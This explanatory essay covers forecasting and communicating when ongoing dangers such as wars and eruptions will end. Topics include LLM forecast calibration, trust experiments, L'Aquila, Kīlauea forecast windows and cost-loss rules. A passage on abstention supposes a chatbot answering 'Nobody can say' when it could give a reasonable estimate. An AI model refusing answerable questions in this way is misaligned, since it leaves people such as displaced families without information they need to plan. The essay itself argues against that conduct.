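They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and the calibration error from 0.10 to 0.03. Platt scaling did nearly as well, with a Brier score of 0.129. The human crowd scored 0.061, so most of the gap remained after the correction. (Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, well behind the forecasting systems that now match superforecasters.)

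The width of the distribution predicted how large the errors would be, which may be the more useful result. When the researchers instead asked the models how confident they were in their forecasts, the answers predicted the size of the errors poorly.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also worked better than Platt scaling on unfamiliar questions. On Kalshi, it lowered the calibration error of the model Qwen3-32B from 0.10 to 0.06, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.15. But correcting a model's confidence does not add to its knowledge, and the corrected Brier score was still 0.228, not much better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

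Dai and colleagues tested only yes-or-no questions. A forecaster could correct a whole survival function by applying the method to a series of deadlines. But the calibrator treats each question separately, so it might give a higher chance that the war ends by June than by July, which is a contradiction. Platt scaling avoids this if it applies the same rising curve to every deadline, although a correction fitted to deadlines a few months away may be wrong for deadlines ten years away.

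### Whether a model should decline to answer

"I don't know" is a good answer to a question about a stranger's birthday, because a wrong date has almost no value. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues more generally that some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is, and that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining. Questions about when something will happen are different because a forecaster who cannot name the date can often still rule out some dates and compare the chances of others.

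For example, a family that has fled the fighting and can rent a flat until the end of 2027 needs to know the chance that they will need it for longer. UNIAN's answer puts that chance at 20–25%. If a model answers "Nobody can say", the family has to guess, even if the model could have given a reasonable estimate. The 2015 forecast for the volcano Sinabung also gave no end date, but it helped the government plan evacuations.

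A wide distribution can also express near-total ignorance. If a model cannot predict whether a danger will last weeks or decades, it can spread its probability over that whole range. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting a narrower range would not improve its expected score.

Abstaining is still justified in some cases, most clearly when nobody has checked the model's forecasts on similar questions. Dixon recommends using a model's probabilities only within the range of cases where tests have shown them to be reliable. Outside that range, the system should abstain, look for more evidence or refer the question to a person. Tests on thousands of market questions with short deadlines do not show that a chatbot can forecast the length of a war.

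If the true chance of fighting in 2028 is close to the 77% from Gott's rule, a family that relies on the chatbot's 20–25% may turn down a longer lease on its rented flat when it will probably need one. Without any number, the family might have been more careful. Gott's rule could be the one that is wrong, but neither figure comes with a record of success on similar wars.

A model may also lack basic facts about the present. If it cannot search the news, it may have no information about a ceasefire that began yesterday, and a probability distribution based on older information cannot make up for that. Kirichenko and colleagues include outdated knowledge among the reasons to abstain. If the question is unclear, it is more useful to ask whether "end" means a ceasefire or a treaty than to forecast or refuse.

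A model can abstain without withholding everything. Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer as an abstention if it states its uncertainty or answers only part of the question. By that definition, a chatbot could decline to give a date or a percentage for the war in Ukraine and still explain that a truce would probably come well before a treaty. Telegraf's ChatGPT did roughly this. But someone deciding on a lease would also need to know whether the model had any basis for estimating the chance of fighting in 2028.

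## How people react to a forecast without a firm date

A volcanologist who is certain that nobody can name an end date may sound as confident as one who names a day. But the first answer still frustrates a family in a shelter, even if they trust the volcanologist and understand probabilities, because it does not help them decide what to do.

### Confidence, width and usefulness

The confidence of a forecast is the probability the forecaster gives to a range, and the width of the range is the distance between its two ends. How useful a forecast is also depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a family that has fled an eruption wants to know whether a 12-month lease on a flat will be long enough. The table compares four invented answers.

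| Answer | Confidence | Width | Help with the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 90% chance that it will last between 2 and 50 years" | High | 48 years | Clear: 12 months is almost certainly too short |
| "There is a 50% chance that it will last between 2 and 50 years" | Moderate | 48 years | Some: there is at least an even chance that 12 months is too short |
| "There is a 90% chance that it will last between 11 and 13 months" | High | 2 months | Little: 12 months is in the middle of the range |
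| "Nobody can give a date" | Complete, but only about what people know | Unlimited | None |

The first answer settles the question despite its very wide range, because the whole range lies beyond 12 months, while the narrow third answer leaves it open. The 2015 forecast of 10 to 139 more years for Soufrière Hills would have been precise enough for a family choosing a lease, but not for one deciding whether to keep land for its grandchildren.

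Listeners can also misunderstand what a forecaster is confident about. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues separates direct uncertainty, about the quantity itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. Someone who hears a confident expert may expect both to be small, but the two can differ. Seismologists have excellent evidence about how aftershocks decline and still cannot say when the last one will come. The Singapore laboratory gave exact end dates for COVID-19 based on a poor model.

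Even professional users want help turning a probability into a decision. In *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin (2015) surveyed 50 people from organisations interested in such forecasts, including water managers, health services and tourism businesses. Most agreed that their organisation liked information in a form that helped with yes-or-no decisions. Relatively few had clear guidelines on how much statistical confidence they needed before acting, and without such a threshold an organisation cannot decide what to do from a probability alone, even an exact one.

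*Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a theoretical discussion, suggests that not knowing is more frustrating when the facts already exist than when nothing has been settled yet. If so, evacuees may find it harder to wait for an official decision that they think someone has already made than to wait for a volcano to stop erupting. The experiments below did not test this prediction.

### Trust in a number and in its source

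Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

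The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments as standardised differences from the group that saw no uncertainty. A value of −0.5 means that average trust was half a standard deviation lower. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
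| A sentence saying that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore reduced trust in the number only slightly, and trust in the source hardly at all. A vague statement of doubt reduced both more. A person who hears only that an eruption "could last a long time" is more like the people who were given the vague statement than those who were given a range.

When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range in the second experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. They may have had no way to tell whether a range was wide for an unemployment figure. Evacuees would probably notice the width of a range of end dates, because they would be trying to plan around it.

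In the third experiment, about 1,200 people read different versions of a report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some versions included the words "range between 17,000 and 215,000", which is nearly as wide, in proportion, as 10 to 139 years. Adding the range after the 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range alone reduced it by more than a third of a standard deviation. This is one result about unemployment, but it suggests that a forecaster with a wide range of end dates should also give the median.

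On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw the rate given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the number was less certain than readers who saw no range did, but they did not trust the number or the statisticians significantly less.

All these numbers described the present or the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. In May 2020 they told some of 2,309 British adults that about 591 people a day were expected to die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and told others that about 555 a day had died in the past week. Again, some people also saw a range (371 to 1,081 for the forecast), and some saw a sentence about uncertainty.

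Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.12 with no stated uncertainty, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with the sentence. The pattern was similar for the forecast and the past week's figure, and trust in the source did not change significantly in any group. A larger study tested a present-day statistic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, while the sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

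Other studies found partly different results. Kerr and colleagues mention an experiment in which people trusted scientists in general less after seeing predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. However, in the fourth of the 2020 experiments, on migration to Britain, people's attitudes to immigration made no difference to how they reacted to uncertainty.

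The participants in the COVID-19 studies were living through a real danger, which makes the studies more relevant than a survey about tigers. But they only rated what they read and had no decision to make. None of them had to trust a forecast that left open whether they could go home this year or in ten years.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

People may dislike an adviser who sounds unsure without disliking advice that contains uncertainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished these reactions in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

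Participants rated confident advisers more highly than advisers who were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who expressed uncertainty in the advice than one who gave certain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

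People may rate advice highly without following it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people followed it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, sports fans predicted the scores of coming games and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. The others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast, and earned a small bonus if their choice was accurate.

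In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small. In the largest study, with 3,842 American football fans, they chose the model's forecast 33.1% of the time with a range and 30.4% without one. The model was more accurate than the fans, so most of them would have done better by following it more often.

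One of the 12 studies was about a danger in progress. In July 2020, 3,622 Americans predicted total US deaths from COVID-19 by 1 August, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. Those who saw only a best guess moved 48% of the way towards it on average, compared with 52% for those who also saw a 95% range. In another study, about other survey takers' preferences, 75% and 95% ranges had almost the same effect.

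Evidence of past accuracy had less consistent effects. In one baseball study, people chose the model about nine percentage points more often when they were shown its past performance. In the next study, they chose it five points less often, although it still predicted better than they did. Publishing a record of hits and misses is good practice for other reasons, but forecasters cannot count on it to make people believe them more.

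The findings of these studies apply best to forecasts that include a central estimate and a moderate range. The bonuses were at most a few dollars, and an error in a baseball forecast does no serious harm. The 2023 studies also did not include an adviser who declined to give any number.

### Reading confidence into a chatbot's answer

People often have only a language model's prose to judge its confidence by. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how far this misleads people. They showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and compared people's confidence in each answer with the model's own confidence and with whether the answer was right.

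People overestimated how accurate models' answers were when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

If the same is true of forecasts, a long list of factors that could affect the end of a war may make a chatbot seem better informed than it is. But the study's questions had known answers that a reader could look up, unlike the date a war will end. Better wording also helps only if the model has a useful internal estimate, which is less likely for the length of a war than for a trivia question.

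### Decisions made with and without probabilities

Trust matters little if people make worse decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used a game about icy roads to test people's decisions. LeClerc (2014) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

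The game was played by 304 students, and LeClerc kept 284 of them for the analysis. Each student managed a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Every night, the student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 of game money on salting the roads. If the student did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. Since salting cost one-sixth of the penalty, it saved money on average when the probability of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. A student who made the best decisions would have earned about $5 to $10 in real money.

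One group saw only the forecast temperature. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The fourth saw the temperature and advice on whether to salt, which a computer calculated from the probability and the costs. The last two columns of the table cover nights when the chance of freezing was close to 17%.

| Information added to the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best decisions | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when it was not worthwhile (10–16%) | Did not salt when it was worthwhile (17–23%) |
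|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Players who saw a probability in either form lost less and trusted the forecasts more than players who saw only a temperature. Advice alone made no significant difference. This is a reason not to give people only an instruction, although nobody told the players how the advice took costs into account.

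Players who weren't given probabilities knew that forecasts could be wrong and allowed for it, but they had to guess how large the error might be. Among those who described a temperature threshold for salting, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing.

The benefits depended on which forecasts players saw first. Each player had 60 nights of fairly accurate forecasts and 60 nights on which the typical error was twice as large. The table covers the players who began with the accurate forecasts, a little over half of the total. Among those who began with the less accurate ones, probabilities did not significantly improve decisions or trust. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less than the players who saw those first. Probabilities may help less if a forecaster starts giving them after several bad misses.

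The game also gave players feedback every night, which people in a long danger rarely get. After a few weeks, they could see what a 20% chance of frost was like. A family that hears one forecast of how long an eruption will last gets no such practice, so the game is better evidence about daily forecasts, such as the chance of a damaging aftershock, than about forecasts of when the danger will end.

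### The strain of waiting

Uncertainty can also be unpleasant in itself. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) measured stress in 45 volunteers. On each of 320 trials, a volunteer saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether a snake was under it. Every snake came with a painful electric shock to the hand. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

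The researchers used each volunteer's guesses to estimate the probability p that the volunteer gave to a shock at each moment. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and zero when a shock is certain. Volunteers reported more stress when this figure was higher, so they found an even chance of a shock more stressful than a nearly certain one. This held even after the researchers allowed for the number of recent shocks. The volunteers' pupils and the sweat on their skin followed the same pattern.

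The stress may have been useful, because volunteers whose stress rose and fell more closely with their uncertainty also guessed better. They could use the extra alertness to learn which rock was dangerous, but people waiting for an eruption to end may have nothing useful to learn.

The experiment tested uncertainty about whether a shock would come, rather than when a danger would end. Older experiments on rats are a little more relevant because they involved timing, and rats that could predict or control when shocks came showed weaker stress responses. If the p(1 − p) pattern also held for waiting, evacuees who learned that they would almost certainly not go home this month might feel less stress than those who thought they had an even chance each week, even though the news was worse. Forecasters can often make such short-term forecasts even when they don't know when the danger will end.

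However, these laboratory results may not apply to evacuees in a shelter. The volunteers received real shocks, but they had agreed to them and knew the session would soon end. Evacuees also have to cope with lost income, crowding and fear for their homes, stresses that even a perfect forecast would not remove.

### Why experts offer certainty they lack

The economist Charles Manski of Northwestern University uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. The National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018) summarises a talk in which Manski gave the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which publishes a single estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, of what a proposed law will cost the US government over ten years.

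Manski thinks such experts assume more than their data can support, though he does not accuse them of fraud. He thinks they do this because the scientific community rewards strong and novel findings and the public wants clear recommendations. He also speculates that analysts at the budget office may believe that members of Congress cannot cope with uncertainty, or that an agency with a good reputation should not change its methods. He points out that similar estimates in Britain do include uncertainty.

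The audience can add to the pressure. *When leaders disclose uncertainty* notes that people value both honesty and confidence in leaders, and describes an earlier study in which participants advised others to make overly optimistic predictions. An official who shares that preference may announce an early end date to keep people's spirits up. Journalists can also add certainty that the forecaster never claimed, as they did with the Singapore laboratory's end dates. Manski calls such exaggerated reporting media overreach.

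Manski mainly worries that people will eventually stop believing the numbers. The salting game offers some support, since players trusted the forecasts less when the errors were larger, but it does not show that a whole institution would lose its reputation this way. As an example of better practice, Manski cited a US National Weather Service message during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, which described the event as "unprecedented" and all its impacts as "unknown". The message was candid but did not include how long the flooding might last.

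Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) that experts have a duty to state how much they know. Experts who don't say how good the evidence is leave people to guess, and fail those who guess wrongly.

A survey from October 2005 shows how such guesses can go wrong. Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts for the probability that H5N1 bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts who were about to meet them gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks the technology experts had probably noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But a 10% chance was good reason to worry, because the disease might kill 15% of the people who caught it.

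The extensive news coverage of H5N1 left out the 10% figure. When no pandemic followed, anyone who had imagined a 70% chance could easily have concluded that the experts were alarmist. Similarly, people who hear that an evacuation "may take some time" will judge the officials against whatever length of time they imagined.

Fischhoff accepts that experts have reasons for keeping quiet. Some think a probability would look too precise, some expect to be misunderstood or punished, and others have never learned how to express uncertainty. The trust experiments suggest that experts overestimate how much credibility they would lose by giving a range, but that their fear has some basis when they only admit to doubt. Fischhoff also warns that very hesitant advice can be worse than none if it leaves room for other people's overstated claims. An expert who answers "nobody can know" while a website offers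 an exact date runs this risk.

### Whether doubt becomes an excuse for inaction

A serious objection to this duty is that stating doubt gives people a reason to do nothing. The tobacco industry, for example, argued for years that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. Josh Miller remarks in *Is there any scientific evidence that humans don’t like uncertainty?* (2020) that some people find uncertainty convenient because it allows wilful ignorance and plausible deniability. A government that does not want to pay for permanent housing could likewise point out that nobody knows how long an eruption will last.

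The salting game supports part of this objection. When the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, salting was worthwhile, but players who saw the percentage salted only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for players who saw only a temperature. Those who saw the percentage seem to have found a fairly low number too reassuring. The effect was much weaker when the forecast expressed the same chance as a number of days out of 100.

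Over the whole range of probabilities above 17%, however, players who saw a probability in either form salted 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Players without probabilities also salted less often when the forecasts became less accurate. On nights when salting was worthwhile, their rate fell from 63% to 58%, while the rate for players with probabilities rose from 64% to 72%. Players with probabilities could see that a less accurate forecast meant a greater chance of frost, but the others seem to have stopped taking the forecasts seriously.

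People's reactions may also depend on what is uncertain. Taylor and colleagues describe research in which people supported action on climate change more strongly when they heard that the time until an impact was uncertain than when they heard the probability of the impact by a particular year, although both versions contained the same information. This is encouraging for end dates, which are also a matter of when and not whether, but in that research the harm had not yet begun. When a danger is already in progress, uncertainty about its end could encourage people to prepare for a long wait or to hope for a short one.

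A warning stated with certainty does not guarantee action either. When Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in September 2008, officials warned that people who stayed faced "certain death". About 40% of the residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed anyway, according to a news report that LeClerc cites. Those who stayed may have lacked transport or money, or may have remembered earlier false alarms, so this does not show that a probability would have worked better.

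Leaving out uncertainty can also make people too ready to act. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues say that omitting uncertainty from the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons helped lead to war. An official inquiry later found that the published dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

None of the experiments can show how people would behave with their homes or lives at stake. Fischhoff points out that low stakes can lead to better decisions, because people are calmer, or to worse ones, because they make less effort. Experimenters also describe the task clearly, which removes distractions but can remove useful context, such as whether a family's neighbours are packing to leave.

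The experiments are even less informative about governments and companies that benefit from delay. A student in a salting game wants to find the right answer, but a ministry may already have chosen one and want to justify it. The Sinabung forecast of "several more years" also gave no end date, but it gave officials less of an excuse than "nobody knows" would have.

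## What a report should say when the end cannot be dated

For much of 2026, the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory published the dates between which Kīlauea would probably next produce lava fountains. It withdrew these date ranges in September because its method had stopped working. It kept publishing updates without them, and these updates show how much scientists can report when they have no date.

### The withdrawn windows at Kīlauea

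Johanson (2026), in *Volcano Watch*, describes how the observatory had made its forecast windows since the fifth episode of the eruption. Each episode drains the magma chamber, and the ground above it sinks and tilts inwards. During the pause that follows, the chamber refills and the ground tilts back. Fountains usually returned once the ground had recovered about as much tilt as it had lost, so scientists could use the rate of recovery to estimate when it would reach that point. People downwind used the windows to prepare for falling ash and volcanic glass. Johanson warned in May that the windows would "almost certainly end some day", probably because the volcano would start to behave differently.

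That happened about four months later. After episode 54 ended on 25 August, the ground recovered unevenly, and on 1 September the observatory had no forecast, according to Big Island Video News' *Kīlauea Volcano Update for Tuesday, September 1* (2026). By 4 September it had enough data for a window of 7 to 13 September, as Big Island Video News' *Kīlauea Volcano Update* (2026) reported. On 10 September the USGS (2026), which runs the observatory, changed the window to 10–11 September. Lava had overflowed from one vent 50 times in three days, which usually happens shortly before fountains, and the ground had recovered 12.4 of the 12.7 microradians of tilt it had lost. (One microradian is a tilt of a millimetre per kilometre.)

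However, the tilt had already passed the target on 7 September, when it reached 13.2 microradians, and no fountains had followed. This was a warning that the method might be failing, though not proof, because the target had always varied a little. By 18 September the observatory said that forecast windows could "no longer be modeled", according to Big Island Now's *Forecast window for next eruptive event at Kīlauea continues to remain unknown* (2026).

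The observatory gave scenarios instead of dates. Lava might flow continuously from new vents, fountains might return, more vents might open at the summit, or magma might move into the rift zones on the volcano's sides. The scenarios drew on two earlier eruptions of Kīlauea that also had repeated fountains, Maunaulu (1969) and Puʻuʻōʻō (1983), and these precedents supported different forecasts. Before episode 35 at Puʻuʻōʻō, a fissure opened, but the fountains still came and the usual pattern later resumed. At episode 48, pressure was building towards more fountains, but a new fissure opened instead and erupted continuously. The Puʻuʻōʻō eruption then went on until 2018, so the end of the fountains did not mean that the eruption was about to end.

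On 7 October the USGS (2026) explained why the pattern had probably broken. The vents had grown higher during the eruption, so magma needed more pressure to get out of them. That pressure was also enough to force magma into cracks left by a 2018 collapse, as had happened a week earlier. The scenarios now included an end to the current series of eruptions, according to GeekWeek's *Najaktywniejszy wulkan świata. Naukowcy alarmują, to dzieje się w rejonie Kīlauea*.

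None of the scenarios had a probability, although the USGS (2026) had said the day before that the most likely were continued activity at the existing vents and activity along another set of cracks. With so few precedents, any probability would have been mostly judgement, but even a rough one would have helped residents who wanted to know whether to expect more ash by Christmas.

Episode 55 came on 17 October, five weeks after the last forecast window had closed. The ground then began to recover steadily, and the observatory published a new window, "presuming" that the old pattern had returned (Big Island Video News, *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists*, 2026). The table compares the windows with what happened.

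| Date of update | Episode | Window | Fountains began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 55 | 7–13 September | 17 October |
| 10 September | 55 | 10–11 September | 17 October |
| 20 October | 56 | 27 October–6 November | 5 November |
| 26 October | 56 | 31 October–6 November | 5 November |
| 11 November | 57 | 16–21 November | 23 November |
| 18 November | 57 | 20–23 November | 23 November |

In its update of 26 October, the USGS (2026) moved the forecast window for episode 56 because the ground had stopped rising, and repeated that the pattern might not last. The episode fell inside both the original and revised windows, according to Maui Now's *Episode 56 of the ongoing Halemaʻumaʻu eruption began at 12:10 PM HST* (2026). The first window for episode 57, from Big Island Video News' *Kīlauea Volcano Update for Wednesday, November 11* (2026), closed just over a day before the episode began.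 GeekWeek's *Najaktywniejszy wulkan świata gotuje się do wybuchu. Eksperci alarmują* (2026) gives the revised window, and the fountains began at 12:15 a.m. on its last day, according to Semana's *La impresionante erupción del volcán Kilauea este lunes 23 de noviembre* (2026).

Three of the six windows therefore contained the start. Counting only the last window before each episode would raise the score to two out of three, but some people had made plans around the earlier windows. Nobody can check whether the windows were calibrated, because the observatory did not attach probabilities to them.

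All these windows were for the start of an episode, which is much easier to forecast than the end of an eruption. By September the observatory had seen this eruption produce fountains 54 times, and it could measure progress towards a known target. The eruption will end only once, and nobody knows what tilt or pressure would mark its end, so forecasters can rarely narrow an end date to a few days. Like the observatory, they can still state the assumption behind a forecast, withdraw the forecast when the assumption fails, and keep reporting what is happening and what could come next.

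### Reassurance at L'Aquila

By late March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken the area around the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had caused alarm by predicting a large one from radon gas measurements, a method that seismologists did not accept. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock frightened many residents. The next day the government's Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientific advisers, met briefly in the city.

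According to the minutes, the scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely, though they did not rule it out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, had told a television interviewer that there was no danger. He said the small shocks were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

The explanation was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so a few months of small shocks cannot make a large one much weaker. Swarms like this usually die out without a large earthquake, but while they last, the chance of one is higher than normal.

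A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, killing 309 people. Many families there traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. One shock had come late the previous evening and another just after midnight, but relatives of some of the dead later testified that their families had stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution's case was about poor risk assessment and false reassurance, but many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. An appeal court acquitted the six in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

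The residents had to decide where to sleep that night, and they could do that without knowing when the swarm would end. An honest answer could have been "A large earthquake this week is unlikely, but more likely than usual. If your house is old and weak, you have good reason to sleep elsewhere after a strong shock."

### Decisions that need no end date

Many decisions about protection come up again every day or week. Let C be the cost of keeping a measure for one more period, L the loss it would avoid if the harm occurred in that period, and p the probability of that harm. Keeping the measure costs C for certain, while dropping it costs pL on average. The measure is therefore worth keeping as long as

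p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule, which the salting game also used. It requires only a probability for the next period, so the council can apply it each week without knowing the end date.

Suppose a town of 2,000 people lies below an erupting volcano. Keeping one person away costs $700 a week in housing and lost income. If a flow of hot gas and rock reached the town while people were living there, it would kill 20% of them. Governments often put a money value on preventing a death when they plan safety measures, and this one uses $5 million. The avoided loss is then 20% of $5 million, or $1 million per resident. (Damage to houses does not count, because an evacuation does not prevent it.) The threshold is

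C/L = 700/1,000,000 = 0.07% a week.

If scientists put the chance of such a flow at 1% a week, the evacuation is clearly worth keeping. The council does not need a precise figure, since any estimate between 0.2% and 3% leads to the same decision. The number of residents makes no difference either, because costs and losses grow with it at the same rate.

This calculation can use an estimate of the probability that the eruption has ended. If the chance of a flow is 1% a week during the eruption and zero afterwards, p is 1% multiplied by the probability that the eruption is continuing. Families should stay away until that probability falls below 7%. If scientists are 80% sure that the eruption is over, p is still 0.2%, almost three times the threshold, so families should not yet return.

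Other measures have different thresholds. A farmer who works in the town for 40 hours a week is there only 24% of the time, so the avoided loss falls to about $240,000. If staying away costs the farmer $300 a week, the threshold is about 0.13%. At p = 0.1%, the council could let farmers in by day but still not let anyone sleep there.

The same reasoning applies to L'Aquila. The earthquake killed the equivalent of about 0.4% of the city's population. If the chance of such an earthquake on a given night had been one in a thousand (an invented figure), avoiding the risk would have been worth about $20 to the average resident. That would not justify evacuating a city of 70,000 people, but it might justify spending a night in the car, particularly for someone whose house was ten times as dangerous as the average.

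The rule has limits. The $5 million is a political judgement, and doubling it would halve the threshold. Moving people in and out also costs money, so it makes little sense to bring them home for a week. For decisions that commit people for years, such as whether to build a new school elsewhere, the council does need an estimate of how long the danger will last.

### The all-clear and the hazard that remains

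Episode 55 at Kīlauea ended at 9:03 a.m. on 17 October, and the USGS (2026) announced it eight minutes later. The same notice warned that people could still be hurt by gas near the vents, glassy fragments that the wind could lift again, and hot lava that might keep moving for days. The area around the crater rim, which is prone to cracks and landslides, stayed off limits, as it had been since 2007.

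Two weeks earlier, earthquakes at the summit had become less frequent after almost 100 in a day. MundoNow's *Nearly 100 Earthquakes Strike Kīlauea* (2026) told visitors that this did not mean closed areas had reopened, and that they should wait for an official notice. An all-clear should be equally specific, naming the measure that is ending, the area it covers, the hazards that remain, and the signs that would bring it back.

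Some hazards remain long after an eruption ends. At Soufrière Hills, on Montserrat, a large lava dome still stands above the south of the island, although it stopped growing in February 2010. Domes can collapse years, decades or even millennia after an eruption, according to *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context* (2020). Heavy rain, earthquakes or hot fluids that weaken the rock can trigger a collapse. In October 1998, rain from Hurricane Mitch caused one at Casita, a roughly 8,000-year-old complex of lava domes in Nicaragua, and the debris killed more than 2,500 people.

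The study estimates the chance that a flow from the dome will reach different parts of Montserrat within 5, 10 or 20 years. No such flows had occurred since 2013, which could mean that the activity had ended or that flows had become very rare. The model includes both possibilities and uses the durations of past dome eruptions to estimate when the activity might end.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that, before considering the quiet, there is an even chance that the activity has ended, and that otherwise it will continue. After seven years without a flow, the chance of one in the next five years depends on how often flows occur during continuing activity:

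| Average rate if activity continues | Chance of a flow in the next five years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 0.1% |
| One in 7 years | 14% |
| One in 50 years | 4% |

If flows were frequent, seven quiet years would be strong evidence that they had ended. If they were very rare, a flow in the next five years would be unlikely even if they had not ended. The chance of a flow in those five years is highest, at about 14%, when the rate is between these extremes. Planners can therefore use 14% as an upper limit without knowing the true rate, though the limit depends on assuming, before counting the quiet years, an even chance that the flows had ended.

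Such estimates matter on Montserrat because officials have to decide whether people can work, visit or live near the volcano again, and whether to support sand mining and tourism there. In the invented town above, each extra week of evacuation costs $1.4 million. When the chance of a flow is 0.2%, letting everyone return a week early saves that sum but adds an expected loss of $4 million. At 0.03%, the expected loss is only $0.6 million, which is less than another week of evacuation would cost.

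Officials may still tend to wait too long to let people return, because a disaster after an early return makes headlines, while the hardship of a late return falls on evacuees. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for several months, and the large eruption they feared never came. A long closure can also make people less safe if they stop obeying it. On 25 June 1997, flows from Soufrière Hills killed 19 people inside Montserrat's exclusion zone, some of whom had gone there to tend crops. Letting people back in stages can reduce both problems.

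### The parts of a report

The observatory's update of 13 June, before episode 49, had most of what a good report needs. As quoted in Big Island Video News' *Kīlauea Volcano Eruption Episode 49 Window Opens* (2026), the update began with the volcano's present state, including a strong glow from the vents but no overflows. The observatory named 14 and 15 June as the most likely days and gave 16 June a slight chance. It explained that models based on the swelling of the ground agreed with models based on seismic measurements, and warned that slower swelling would make the forecast dates later.

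A report on the end of a danger can follow the same order. The present state comes first because scientists know it best and people need it to make decisions today. The report should include the time of the observations, since a reader may see it days later.

Next, the report should define the end of the danger and give the probability that it will have come by each of several dates. Three dates are usually enough, and they should be ones that matter for people's decisions, such as the start of the school year or the end of a lease. If the forecaster cannot justify percentages, a rougher statement such as "months, not days" is still useful.

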